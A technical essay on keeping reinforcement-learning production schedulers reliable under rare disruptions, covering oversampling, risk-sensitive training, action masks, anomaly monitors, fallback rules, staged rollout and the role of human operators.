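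*Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls choosing the range of training values an "inherently brittle process", because a narrow range gives too little variety and a wide one reduces performance. In that study, experts estimated the uncertain property of their laser at about 2, and the policy trained on values from 1.5 to 2.5. Planners would find it much harder to put limits on the worst outage their plant could have. Some methods widen the range as the policy improves. *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (Curtis, Li and colleagues, 2025) goes further and uses a program that learns which values to sample, though people still have to decide which properties can vary.

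### Can varied training prepare a policy for new events?

Nobody can list every possible disruption, but a policy may not need to train on each one, because it responds to the state of the factory, whatever the cause. A flood and a strike both stop machines and make queues grow, so a policy that has trained with many combinations of stopped machines, for many lengths of time, might handle a strike that nobody simulated. If its inputs include recent events, the policy could also learn to adapt. For example, a few slow repairs could indicate that the next one will be slow too. The laser study trains policies to adapt in a similar way to properties they cannot observe directly.

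The evidence for this argument mostly concerns familiar kinds of variation. The drone test varied the same properties as the training did, and Curtis and colleagues claim robustness only for the properties that training randomises. At Infineon, Stöckermann and colleagues found that diverse training data helped policies generalise to other loads and breakdown patterns. None of these studies tested the argument directly. A direct test would leave one kind of disruption, such as several machines failing at once, out of training. Engineers would then check whether a policy trained on various other disruptions handled it better than one trained only on ordinary breakdowns.

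The argument is plausible for events that stop machines or lengthen queues. It is much weaker for a frozen production database, because training on stopped machines does not prepare a policy for data that looks normal while the real queues grow.

### Making rare events common in training

Randomisation leaves the frequency of disruptions partly to chance, whereas oversampling deliberately raises it and then corrects for the increase. *FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) explains the method for edge computing, in which small servers run programs for nearby mobile users. Servers rarely fail, and keeping a backup copy on a second server costs money every day. If failures occur at their natural rate in training, the learning program may learn that backups are not worth the cost.

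Their simulator therefore produces a failure with a raised probability, written ε̂, instead of the true probability ε. It works out the next state and the cost as usual. Before updating its estimate of an action's value, the program multiplies the new result by an importance weight, the true probability divided by the one used in the simulator:

$$w = \begin{cases} \epsilon/\hat\epsilon & \text{if the event occurs} \\ (1-\epsilon)/(1-\hat\epsilon) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

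Take policy A, which earns 100 on a normal day and loses 1,000 in the event, and the more cautious policy B, which earns 99 and loses 200. The event has a daily probability of 0.001, and the simulator raises this to 0.1. Each event then has a weight of 0.01 and each normal day a weight of 1.11. The weighted average for A is

$$0.1 \times 0.01 \times (-1000) + 0.9 \times 1.11 \times 100 = 98.9$$

which is its true average. But 10,000 simulated days now contain about 1,000 events instead of ten. With ordinary sampling, about 21% of training runs of that length would select the policy with the lower average. With oversampling, practically none would. Ordinary simulation would need about 860,000 days to compare the two policies as precisely.

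Oversampling with weights more reliably finds the policy that is best at the event's true frequency, but it does not make the policy more cautious. At one event in 1,000 days, the best policy is still A. Without the weights, training would optimise the policy for a plant where the event happens every ten days. A would then average −10 and B 69.1, so the program would select B.

Siew and colleagues start by simulating failures half the time, then adjust the rate to match the share of the total cost that failures cause. They prove that their basic method converges to the best policy for the true failure rate. The method corrects for the simulated failure rate one step at a time. This is harder with evolution strategies, which score whole runs, because the weights for all the days in a run must be multiplied. In a 30-day run with the event on 10% of days, a typical run has three events and a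 weight of about 0.00002, while the 4% of runs with no event have a weight of 23 and would dominate the result. A milder scheme would put at least one event in half of the runs, which gives weights of about 0.06 for runs with an event and 1.9 for the others.

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Robust Scheduling Under Disruptions Using Transformers and Monte Carlo Simulation*, tested oversampling on job shops with 10 to 50 jobs. A neural network predicts how well a schedule will perform in each scenario. The program then samples the most harmful scenarios more often and weights them to correct for the oversampling. The reward also penalizes schedules whose worst makespan is much longer than their average. The table compares this method with a version that samples all scenarios equally.

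| Disruption level | Average makespan, equal sampling | Average makespan, oversampling | Worst makespan, equal sampling | Worst makespan, oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75.3 hours | 72.9 hours | 97.8 hours | 91.0 hours |
| Medium | 91.6 hours | 81.8 hours | 145.1 hours | 109.8 hours |
| High | 131.2 hours | 112.1 hours | 250.5 hours | 157.6 hours |

At the high level, oversampling shortened the worst makespan by 37% and the average by 15%. This is a large gain, but the failures were not rare. Machines failed every 20 to 50 hours on average, and repairs averaged one to five hours. The higher levels had more variable processing times and more frequent orders, not longer outages. Zhang and Liu report that their robustness index, the worst makespan divided by the average, rose by 4.9% from the low to the high level, but the makespans in the table give a rise of about 13%.

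Oversampling cannot help with a site-wide power cut that nobody has modelled, because the simulator never produces one. An automated search for harmful cases helps a little. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, treat the environment as an opponent that learns to produce failures, and they estimate failure probabilities with orders of magnitude fewer samples than standard methods. A search like this could find a dangerous combination of breakdowns that no engineer had considered, but it could only combine events already in the simulator.

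The weights also require the event's true frequency, which is hard to know when the event is rare. Suppose the event occurred three times in a plant's 3,000 days of records. The best estimate is once in 1,000 days, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about once in 4,800 days to once in 340. The break-even point of once in 801 days lies within that range, so the records are not enough to determine which policy to use. More simulation would not help, because it adds no data on how often the event occurs in the real plant.

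### Training for the worst outcomes

Another approach is to change the score. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst share of outcomes. If *N* results run from worst to best, *z*₁ to *z_N*, and α is the chosen share, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha N} z_i$$

In 10,000 days with ten events, the worst 1% is 100 days. A averages −10 over these days, with ten at −1,000 and 90 at 100. B averages 69.1, with ten at −200 and 90 at 99. A's average is 0.2 higher than B's over all 10,000 days but 79.1 lower over the worst 100.

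These figures match those for oversampling without weights, because the event makes up 10% of the days in both calculations. In this example, training for the worst 1% of days is therefore equivalent to assuming that the event is a hundred times as common as it is.

Value at risk, a related measure, gives only the threshold where the worst share of days begins. For A, the threshold for the worst 1% of days is 100, the value for a normal day, because event days make up only a tenth of that 1%, so A still looks better than B by this measure. CVaR is more useful for rare events because it includes the size of the losses beyond the threshold.

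Mowbray, Zhang and Del Rio Chanona (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Scheduling of Chemical Production Processes*, trained policies for conditional value at risk (CVaR) in a simulated plant with eight orders and four production units. Distributional reinforcement learning considers the whole range of possible results instead of only their average, but this does not automatically make a policy cautious. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), which trains job-shop policies on past schedules, notes that its policy represents a range of outcomes but would need a different objective for risk-sensitive decisions.

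For the chemical plant, a search program adjusted 60 candidate networks over 150 rounds and ran each one through 50 simulations per round, for a total of 450,000. Each candidate's score was its average over the worst ten of its 50 results, or 20%. Mowbray and colleagues then tested the chosen policy in 500 new simulations. They compared it with a solver that replanned as information arrived but treated uncertain quantities as equal to their expected values. The table gives the average of a combined measure of makespan and lateness over the worst 20% of tests, so lower is better. A release time is the earliest time an order can start.

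| What was uncertain | Solver | Policy trained for the mean | Policy trained for the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due dates | 72.2 | 72.5 | 69.8 |
| Due dates, with release times | 76.5 | 75.6 | 75.5 |
| Processing times | 90.2 | 86.0 | 83.9 |
| Processing times, with release times | 94.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| Both | 93.5 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| Both, with release times | 97.7 | 101.1 | 96.7 |

The policy trained for the worst 20% of results beat the solver in five of the six cases, with an average improvement of 2.29% over all six. But the solver was not optimising for the worst results. Compared with a policy trained for the mean by the same method, the policy trained for the worst 20% did better in four cases and worse in two, with an average improvement of about 1.5%.

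Even that comparison is uncertain. In the last case, the policy trained for the worst 20% also had a better mean than the policy trained for the mean (73.2 against 75.3, a difference of about three standard errors). The search therefore seems to miss the best policy by about as much as the choice of objective changes the results.

Three of the six policies trained for the worst 20% also broke a scheduling constraint in about one test in 500. Mowbray and colleagues attribute such violations to cases that never came up in the 50 simulations used to judge a candidate. More simulations would help but take more computation. A batch of 50 has only about a 5% chance of including an event that occurs in one run in 1,000. Even when scored on its worst results, a policy cannot learn about an event that is missing from them, so rare events usually need to be oversampled as well. The worst share of results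 must then be calculated with weights that correct for the oversampling, or it will contain far too many rare events.

Learning from the worst outcomes can take a lot of data even without very rare events. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 30 training runs of a million steps each on a small test problem. In every run, the learned policy cut the average of the worst costs from 2.21 to 0.73. A million steps is practical for a problem that small, but much less so for a simulator with a thousand machines.

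Errors in the model of uncertainty can outweigh the benefit of a cautious objective. Mowbray and colleagues took a policy trained for the mean and tested it in a plant where the limits on processing times differed from those in training. An error of one time step raised the average cost by at most 3.6%. An error of two steps raised it by about 10% and made the worst 20% of results 15% to 20% worse, a much larger change than training for the worst 20% had achieved. None of these tests included breakdowns, so the study supports cautious training for everyday uncertainty rather than for rare events.

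### What caution costs

Over 1,000 days with one event, B gives up 999 on the normal days and saves 800 during the event, so it loses 199 overall, or about 0.2 a day. A plant that could not survive a loss of 1,000 might accept this small loss in return for the protection.

Under the same objective, B would still score better on the worst 1% of days if the event came only once in 20 years, even though B would then cost far more than it saves. It would score better for any event more frequent than once in about 219 years. Managers who choose the worst 1% may not realise they have accepted this trade-off, so it is worth working out the break-even frequency before training starts.

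Training a policy to be cautious sometimes lowers its average reward only slightly. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) compares a cautious policy with an ordinary one on an eight-stage job assignment problem. Over 10,000 tests, the cautious policy's average reward was 0.7% lower and its standard deviation was 3.8% smaller. The paper attributes the small differences to the difficulty of controlling risk in that problem. A scheduling policy may have equally little control over its worst week in a plant with no spare machine.

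More caution is not always safer. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) studies when to repair a machine that gradually wears out. Cautious policies repaired it earlier and tended to have better guaranteed performance when an adversary disturbed the state, but the most cautious setting did not give the best guarantee. In a factory, repairing early also takes a working machine out of service, which could delay orders if the queue is already long.

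Cautious timetables often include slack, or extra time around operations that might run late. Slack can make a plan look more robust without improving production. If the EDD timetable in the two-machine example starts with four empty hours, it correctly predicts when the jobs will finish after the breakdown, but total tardiness is still 12 hours. Although slack helps customers who need a reliable delivery date, a policy rewarded for accurate predictions can increase its reward by promising later dates.

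### Retraining after conditions change

Retraining adapts a policy after the plant has changed, using data from the changed plant. Engineers update the simulator, for example with new repair times or a new product mix. They then continue training the old policy or train a new one from scratch, test the result on held-out data, and deploy it if it outperforms the old policy. Keeping some old scenarios in the training data reduces the risk that the policy loses the ability to handle them.

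Training can be quick for a small plant. Mowbray and colleagues needed one to two hours to train a policy for eight or fifteen orders on four units. Zhang and Liu report training their preferred network in 94.5 minutes on a server with a powerful graphics processor. These times exclude collecting the data, correcting the simulator and checking the new policy. A large fab would also need far more simulation.

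Retraining may still be worthwhile after a long outage, even if the new policy is ready too late to help during it. The queue from one lost week of production can take months to clear, so engineers could start the simulator from the actual queue and train a policy for the recovery. They would have much less to guess than before the outage, because they would know which machine had failed and how many jobs were waiting.

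Preparing for the next outage is harder, because one event is little evidence of how often such events occur. Suppose a plant continually retrains on its last 200 days, weighting each day equally. If those days contain no event, training selects A. If they contain one, the estimated frequency is once in 200 days and training selects B. If the true frequency is once in 1,000 days, there is an 82% chance that the previous 200 days contained no event. About four in five events would therefore occur while A was in use, and the plant would switch to B just after the loss. Switching then would be sensible if one failure made another more likely, as with a damaged machine. If the events are independent, the plant operates with extra caution for 200 days when the risk is no higher than before.

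## Automatic limits, alarms and fallback rules

Retraining usually comes too late for the event that prompts it, and no training method prepares a policy for events that nobody has modelled. Engineers can therefore also add safeguards after training. A single decision may pass through several of them. A filter removes forbidden choices, a fixed rule narrows the remaining ones, a monitor checks whether the situation resembles those seen in training, and a switch hands control to a simpler method if it does not.

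### What an action mask guarantees

When a machine becomes free, the policy gives each waiting lot a probability, and the action mask removes the lots that the machine must not run. Yeganeh and colleagues write the policy that the factory actually follows as

$$\mu(a \mid s) = C(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, s)$$

where π is the trained policy, *s* is the state of the factory, *a* is the chosen lot, and *C* is the function that enforces the constraints. Their example of a constraint is protecting wafers from corrosion. A common method is to give each forbidden lot a score so low that its probability is zero, and the other probabilities grow to fill the gap. If three lots have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% and the machine is not qualified for the first, the other two rise to 73% and 27%.

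Masks make a large difference in training. In *Production Cell Operation Optimization by Reinforcement Learning*, Pálvölgyi, Viharos and colleagues (2026) simulated a real production cell in which two handling units move parts between machines. Three standard algorithms that only received a penalty for impossible moves never finished a product in the steps allowed, but a version of PPO with a mask that blocked those moves did.

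Lassoued and colleagues point out that a policy never learns the constraints if a mask acts only on the network's output, so it still depends on the mask after training. They therefore also tested a method that trains the network itself to avoid invalid choices. Yeganeh and colleagues similarly block corrosion and also penalise it in the reward.

A mask guarantees only the constraints written into it, as Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems*, a review of 148 works. Suppose a lot must enter a furnace within six hours of cleaning, cleaning takes an hour, and the furnace will be down for another ten. A mask that checks only whether the cleaning machine is free and suitable will let the policy start cleaning the lot now, and the lot will then wait nine hours for the furnace. Blocking that decision requires a constraint that uses the expected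 repair time. A separate program could check the finished schedule and catch the violation, but Liu and colleagues found no direct evidence of an independent checker in the representative systems they examined.

A permitted decision can also be a poor one. Pálvölgyi and colleagues tried three masks. One allowed every physically possible action, one followed the plant's own decision rules, and a hybrid offered the rules' choice plus two other possible actions. The hybrid gave the best training results, but its policy reached only 82% of the throughput of the plant's rules. The policy could have nearly matched the plant by always choosing the rules' action, which the hybrid mask allowed whenever the rules proposed one.

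Stricter masks are not always safer. Pálvölgyi and colleagues cite a warning from Stappert and colleagues that a mask which enforces a mediocre rule can make the policy worse. In a rare event, a strict mask could remove the best option. For example, a plant might forbid making its most valuable product on an old machine, which is sensible while the new machine works but not if it fails for a week. Keeping physical limits and preferences in separate masks helps, because staff can then lift the preferences without allowing anything impossible.

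### Giving the policy less to decide

Engineers can restrict the policy further by letting it act only through rules that plant staff already trust. *DSevolve* (2026) uses this design for job shops with new orders, breakdowns and uncertain processing times. At each event, the policy picks one rule from a library, and that rule dispatches the jobs until the next event.

In the two-machine example, the six possible job orders after the four-hour breakdown lead to between 9 and 14 hours of total tardiness. A policy limited to earliest due date (EDD) and shortest processing time (SPT) can produce only three of those orders, even if it switches rules at every decision, and the worst of the three results in 12 hours. The restriction rules out the two worst orders and leaves the best one available, though in another shop it might rule out the best one too.

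A policy that only tunes an existing rule has even less authority. In *Learning to Score* (2026), the policy adjusts the weights of an existing job scheduler for computing clusters. The paper acknowledges that replacing the scheduler could bring an impressive gain, but raises concerns about the safety of such an agent in production.

The policy that Norman and colleagues trained controls only the number T in a yield rule, which sets how close to its due date a lot must be before it can run on a machine that spoils more wafers. Their simulated area has ten implant machines, which shoot charged atoms into wafers. The rule, not the policy, determines when to change a machine's energy setting, which takes two or three hours. It makes the change only if enough lots are waiting for the new setting and not too many for the current one, and it keeps between two and four of the machines at high energy.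 It also ranks the lots by critical ratio.

Norman and colleagues compared the policy with the best constant T for each combination of workload and planned maintenance. They counted a 16-hour period as on target if at least 95% of its lots finished on time.

| Time in planned maintenance | Lots on high-yield machines, constant T | Lots on high-yield machines, policy | Periods on target, constant T | Periods on target, policy |
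|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 41.5% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| 8% | 33.3% | 39.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 29.9% | 44.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 12% | 34.7% | 52.6% | 100% | 99.2% |

The policy gained more when maintenance interrupted production more often, which Norman and colleagues take as evidence that it benefits from reacting quickly. In exchange, it missed its delivery target in only about three periods out of 400 at the 12% level. However, the maintenance was planned, and the policy's inputs included the hours until each machine's next maintenance, whereas the timing of an unexpected failure is not known in advance.

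Setting even one parameter badly can cause harm. If T is too low, lots wait for a good machine until they are nearly due, and a sudden failure then leaves no time to catch up. A simple remedy is to set T very high, which turns off the waiting and returns the rule to running lots as soon as it can.

A plant can also let the policy control only some of its machines, often the bottlenecks. This limits the direct effects of a bad decision, although the lots still go on to other machines. However, the Infineon team's photolithography-only policy handled new breakdowns less well.

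### Detecting an unfamiliar situation

These limits always apply, even when the policy would do better without them. A monitor instead leaves the policy alone in familiar conditions and raises an alarm when the current situation differs too much from those in training.

The simplest monitor checks whether each input is within the range seen in training. It would catch a queue of 200 jobs if queues in training never went above 40, but it would miss an unusual combination of ordinary values, such as a fairly long queue while the alternative machine is in maintenance. It can also raise too many alarms. If a policy has 1,000 inputs, and each is outside its training range 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, the monitor will flag 63% of decisions.

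A production database that has stopped updating would pass a range check, because every value was normal when the database recorded it. A much simpler test, checking the age of the latest update, works better here. The program can stop using the data once that update is more than, say, ten minutes old.

More elaborate monitors check the inputs in combination. A novelty detector learns a boundary around the training data and flags whatever falls outside it. Another approach is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and measure how much their outputs differ. The networks can be policies or value functions, which estimate how well things will go from a given state. Because they share training data, the networks can all make the same mistake, and the monitor will then miss it because their outputs match.

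In *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) compared these signals in video streaming. A learned policy chose the picture quality, and a simple rule took over when a monitor raised the alarm. They trained the policy on each of six sets of network conditions and tested it on the other five, which gave 30 mismatched pairs of training and test conditions. Without a monitor, the policy usually did worse than the simple rule in these tests, and sometimes much worse than choosing at random.

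All three monitors improved the average and the worst result. Novelty detection had the best average and the best worst case, while disagreement between value functions allowed the highest gains. Disagreement between policies was much less useful, and with it the average result was still worse than random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect that good policies can make different choices even in familiar conditions, so the threshold had to be too tolerant. The same problem seems likely in a factory, where five good policies may disagree about which of two equally urgent lots goes first, even though the order makes no difference.

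In familiar conditions, the policy did worse with the monitors than without them, but it still did better than the simple rule.

No single detector seems to suit every event. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in a simulated spacecraft landing. One detector was best for a stuck control and another for changed physics, though the second had a trade-off with reaction speed. Published gains can also be too optimistic. In the pilot test for *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), giving a detector information about the agent's actions appeared to help at least ten times as much as it did in the stricter main test.

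A plant can also monitor results and raise an alarm when tardiness or throughput gets worse. This needs no model of familiar conditions, but it is slow, because if a lot spends two months in a fab, engineers learn its tardiness only at the end. Queue lengths and the number of lots close to their waiting-time limits change sooner. An outage makes results worse under any scheduler, so to find out whether the policy is at fault, engineers would have to simulate the same outage under the dispatching rules and compare the results.

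### A hundred false alarms for each true one

Even an accurate monitor will mostly raise false alarms if the event is rare enough. Suppose that one decision in 10,000 is truly novel, and a monitor catches 99% of novel decisions but wrongly flags 1% of familiar ones. In 10,000 decisions, it raises 0.99 true alarms on average and 0.01 × 9,999 ≈ 100 false ones. The probability that any given alarm is true is

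$$\frac{0.99 \times 1}{0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 9{,}999} \approx 0.0098$$

or slightly less than 1%. A false-alarm rate of 1% is a realistic assumption. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of familiar data, which flags about 1% of that data by design. In a fab that makes 1,500 decisions a day, this would mean 15 false alarms every day.

To get only one false alarm for each true one, the monitor would have to flag just one familiar decision in 10,000. Engineers can raise the threshold, but the monitor will then miss more real events. They can also require several flags in a row. Rotman and colleagues' novelty detector switched to the simple rule only after three. False flags in a factory are not independent, because the queue hardly changes from one decision to the next. If they were independent, three in a row would occur about once in a million decisions.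 If there is a 90% chance that another false flag follows each one, three in a row occur about 81 times in 10,000 decisions.

The problem is easier when events are long. A week-long outage covers more than 10,000 decisions in such a fab, so a monitor could wait for an hour of steady flags and still react within the first 1% of the outage. Waiting an hour would be much worse after a power cut, because the first few decisions may determine which half-finished lots the plant can save.

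The harm done by false alarms also depends on what each alarm triggers. Staff who are called for every alarm may learn to ignore them. Very little is lost if an alarm only switches a single decision to a dispatching rule. A policy that cuts tardiness by 4% would lose roughly 0.04 percentage points of that gain if the rule made 1% of the decisions. But if each alarm puts the rule in charge for eight hours, 15 false alarms a day would leave the policy in control only about a sixth of the time.

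### Handing control to a fallback

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed about twenty years earlier for process control. It has an uncertified advanced controller, a simpler baseline controller, and a decision module that switches between them. Engineers certify the baseline controller and the decision module in advance.

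This approach is now part of a wider field called runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground and uses a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre as its backup. Runtime assurance is attractive for learned policies because nobody has to prove anything about the neural network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the aim is to limit the network's authority to situations where the safety conditions still hold.

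This scheme suits aircraft better than factories. The roll-and-pull manoeuvre can keep an aircraft clear of the ground if it starts in time, but when the only machine for a step is down for a week, no dispatching rule can prevent late orders. A fallback rule can still guarantee something narrower, such as keeping lots within their waiting-time limits.

Even that depends on the state of the line when the fallback takes over. Suppose the furnace handles two lots an hour, and cleaned lots must enter it within six hours. If the policy has 20 lots cleaned at once, the furnace can take only 12 in time. The other eight will exceed the limit whichever rule takes over. The fallback must therefore take over before more than 12 lots are waiting, or more than six if engineers want to allow for a three-hour furnace failure. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026)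 describes a trigger of this kind, which switches control to the safe policy as soon as a measured safety margin falls to a set minimum.

A larger margin makes the fallback more likely to succeed but takes control away from the policy more often. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) say that existing runtime assurance designs are overly conservative and can in principle still allow safety violations.

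The program could check each decision before carrying it out, instead of using a fixed margin. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses checks during operation so that the baseline controller doesn't have to be proved safe beforehand. In a factory, the program could simulate the policy's next decision with the dispatching rule taking over afterwards, and allow the decision only if every lot stayed within its limit.

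*Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to computing jobs. Its program reverts to a certified reference schedule whenever it cannot certify the learned decisions as safe. It rarely did so, because training had already penalised missed deadlines heavily. This check would be harder in a factory because it would rely on predicted repair and processing times, which are least reliable in a rare event.

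Switching back from a fallback needs its own condition. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the baseline controller in the original Simplex design stays in control permanently once it takes over. The paper's version can retrain the neural network while the baseline controller is in charge, then return control to the network. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a design that returns control only when the system is both safe and stable.

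If the same threshold switches control from the policy to the fallback rule and back, control can flip repeatedly between them. This wastes production time because the policy and the rule may require different set-ups. If control switches every hour, and each switch requires an energy change that takes two or three hours, the machine will hardly process anything. The usual remedy is to set two thresholds and a minimum time before switching back. For example, the rule might take over when 12 lots are waiting and return control only after the queue has stayed below five for a whole shift.

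### When the fallback is unfit too

There is some evidence that simple rules make good fallbacks. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022) compared scheduling policies for a queue. A learned policy had the lowest average cost under the training conditions, but a simple index rule, which ranks waiting jobs by a formula, was more stable when conditions changed. This held even though the cost threshold favoured the learned policy.

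Safeguards can also prevent queues from growing out of control. In tests on computer systems, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (2022) found that without a safeguard policy, delays during live training could be ten times as long as the worst delays with one. Some runs without a safeguard failed completely because the queues kept growing.

But a bad fallback can be worse than none. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trained simulated robots with a recovery controller that took over when they were about to fall. When the recovery controllers were poor enough, one robot fell about three times as often as under ordinary PPO and also failed to learn its task. *SafeExplorer* recommends measuring how often the recovery controller prevents a fall, before using it in training.

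A factory can test its fallback in the same way, by starting simulations from the queues that the policy tends to create and adding a severe event. In the two-machine example, a fallback to EDD during the four-hour breakdown could raise tardiness from 9 hours to 12 by overriding a policy that was about to run the jobs in the best order.

Different events also call for different fallbacks.

| Event | Possible fallback | Why it may fail |
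|---|---|---|
| Week-long bottleneck outage | Tuned dispatching rules | They reorder the queue but cannot add capacity |
| Frozen production database | First in, first out, using the lots physically present | Staff may not know which machines each lot can use |
| Corrupted due dates | A rule that ignores due dates | Urgent orders lose their priority |
| Site-wide power cut | No dispatching until staff confirm the state of each machine | Lots exceed their waiting-time limits meanwhile |

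Stopping is the natural last resort for a robot. A plant can also usually stop sending out jobs without hurting anyone, but pausing has a drawback because the unfinished lots keep ageing.

Few studies have tested fallback switching in manufacturing. In their review, Liu and colleagues found that papers describe fallbacks more often than they show a complete and timely recovery. One study they reviewed had a simple backup method in case the learned job order was inconsistent, but it was never used in the tests. In another, a conventional solver took over when a learned proposal failed a check, but this happened inside the algorithm, not on a factory floor.

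The closest industrial case in Mayerhoff and Schmidt's review has no failure alarm. Kim and colleagues (2024) ran a photolithography scheduler in an AMOLED display plant for a year, longer than the live use reported in any other study in the review. A learned scheduler and a rule-based one each proposed a decision, and the system used a fixed formula based on the plant's performance measures to select one. It made about 480 decisions a day, and the published comparison covers four months.

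The advantage of this design is that the rule is always ready and the program does not need to recognise a rare event. However, the design can only be as good as its formula. If the formula measures immediate effects such as set-up time, it will not reflect problems that a decision causes a week later. Liu and colleagues found no record of how the system behaved after a failure.

### From simulation to limited autonomy

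A plant does not have to rely on all these safeguards from the first day. Mayerhoff and Schmidt recommend starting with decision support in simulation, then moving to shadow mode, then to supervised operation with human override, and only then to limited autonomy for well-defined tasks. They want minimum requirements for each step but find that the field has no shared criteria. A reasonable set might look like this:

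| Stage | What the policy controls | Evidence needed before the next stage | How to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nothing in the real plant | It beats the tuned rules under new loads, and does no worse than them in long outages and with faulty data | Discard the version |
| Shadow mode | Nothing, but it runs on live data | Its decisions arrive in time and break no constraints, and false alarms are manageable | Turn it off |
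| Supervised operation | Decisions that a person has approved | It improves results on the real line, and the switch to the fallback works in a drill | Return to the rules |
| Limited autonomy | A few machines, or settings within fixed limits | Good results over a long period, including some real disruptions, before any extension | Automatic fallback, then an earlier version |

Sixty days of shadow mode in a fab with 1,500 decisions a day produce 90,000 decisions, which is plenty for measuring the monitor's false-alarm rate. Those two months will probably include no rare events, so they provide little evidence of whether the monitor catches them.

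The queues in shadow mode also soon differ from those the policy would have created. If the policy and the existing rule agree on 95% of decisions, the chance that they agree on 100 in a row is below 1%, and a large fab makes 100 decisions in about an hour and a half. After the first disagreement, the records cannot show how the factory would have responded to decisions that were not carried out, and the accuracy of a replay is limited by the accuracy of the simulator.

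Supervised operation is the first real test of the policy's effect on the plant, so it makes sense to start with a small part of the plant. Seagate did this at its Springtown fab with a scheduler based on conventional optimisation, according to Liu and colleagues. After trials from March to May 2022, the scheduler ran continuously from June. As operators validated its decisions, managers gradually extended it to more machines and gave it more influence over dispatching. The same steps would suit a learned policy.

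The best way to find out whether the fallback works is to run a drill. During a quiet shift, engineers can trigger the alarm on purpose and check that the rule takes over, that the machines keep running, and that control returns without switching back and forth. Mayerhoff and Schmidt also call for version records and a way to roll back. Restoring last month's policy is quick, but the queues will have changed since then, so the older version may start in a situation it has never encountered.

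The fallback rules need maintenance. If engineers stop tuning these dispatching rules once the policy takes over, a year of new products and machines could leave them badly out of date by the time an alarm triggers them. A plant can check for this by running the rules in shadow mode while the policy is in control.

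## Why operators remain in the loop

Automatic safeguards still leave people with plenty to do. Engineers have to tune the fallback rules, respond to alarms and decide when a policy may take control again. Whether people should also take part in the policy's decisions is harder to say, partly because human oversight can mean three different things:

- Approval before a decision takes effect, by a person in the loop.
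- Supervision with a right to override, by a person on the loop.
- Responsibility for the results, which a named person can bear without being present when the policy acts.

A plant can drop approval and keep the other two, as Micron did when its engineers stopped deciding on the policy's settings each shift.

### The argument from rare events

The case for keeping operators because of rare events has four premises:

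1. Some events will lie outside what both the policy and the fallback can handle.
2. In those events, people have information or options that the system lacks.
3. People can recognise the event and act in time.
4. Someone must answer for the result.

A person can limit the damage only if the first three hold for the same event. If each held for 80% of severe events, independently of the others, a person would help in about half of them. Someone needs to answer for the result whether or not the three hold, but that doesn't determine what that person should do during the event.

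### Events outside the policy and the fallback

There are almost certainly events that both learned policies and dispatching rules handle badly. A policy may never have trained on a site-wide power cut, and no dispatching rule can identify which half-finished lots are still usable. But an unfamiliar event doesn't always lead to bad scheduling. After a flood that nobody simulated, first in, first out may be adequate once the machines are running again. The argument for keeping operators in the loop therefore depends on a smaller set of events than all those that are unfamiliar.

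The best objection to keeping operators in the loop is that wider training and better data leave fewer kinds of event that the policy can't handle. Suppose a plant is exposed to 50 kinds of severe event, each of which happens once in 50 years on average. It will have about one severe event a year. If engineers add 40 of the 50 kinds to the simulator and the policy learns to handle them, an event from the remaining ten will occur only about once in five years. It would then be hard to justify paying someone to watch the policy all day, though managers would still want someone on call.

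Widening the training takes knowledge that engineers may not have. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, warns that safety-related edge cases are rarely easy to capture in industrial data, and that capturing them takes the expertise of the people who operate the equipment. So even a plant that wants to rely less on its operators during an event will need their help with training beforehand.

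### What a planner can do in an outage

A bottleneck machine that is normally busy 95% of the time needs 19 weeks to clear the backlog from a week-long outage. If it runs 80 hours a week, the outage leaves 76 hours of work to catch up on, and the machine has only four spare hours a week to do it. Reordering the jobs can at most save some set-up time, but a planner has other options.

| Planner's action | Effect | Who else has to agree |
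|---|---|---|
| Add a 16-hour Saturday | Spare capacity rises to 20 hours a week, and the backlog clears in under four weeks | The staff, and whoever pays for the overtime |
| Send 26 hours of work to a supplier | The remaining 50 hours take 12.5 weeks to clear, or 2.5 weeks with the overtime | The supplier, and perhaps the customer |
| Split a lot of 100 parts and run 20 first | At half an hour per part, the customer's most urgent parts are ready after 10 hours instead of 50 | The customer, if it normally takes whole lots |
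| Renegotiate a due date | The work stays the same, but a more urgent job can go first without making this one late | The customer |

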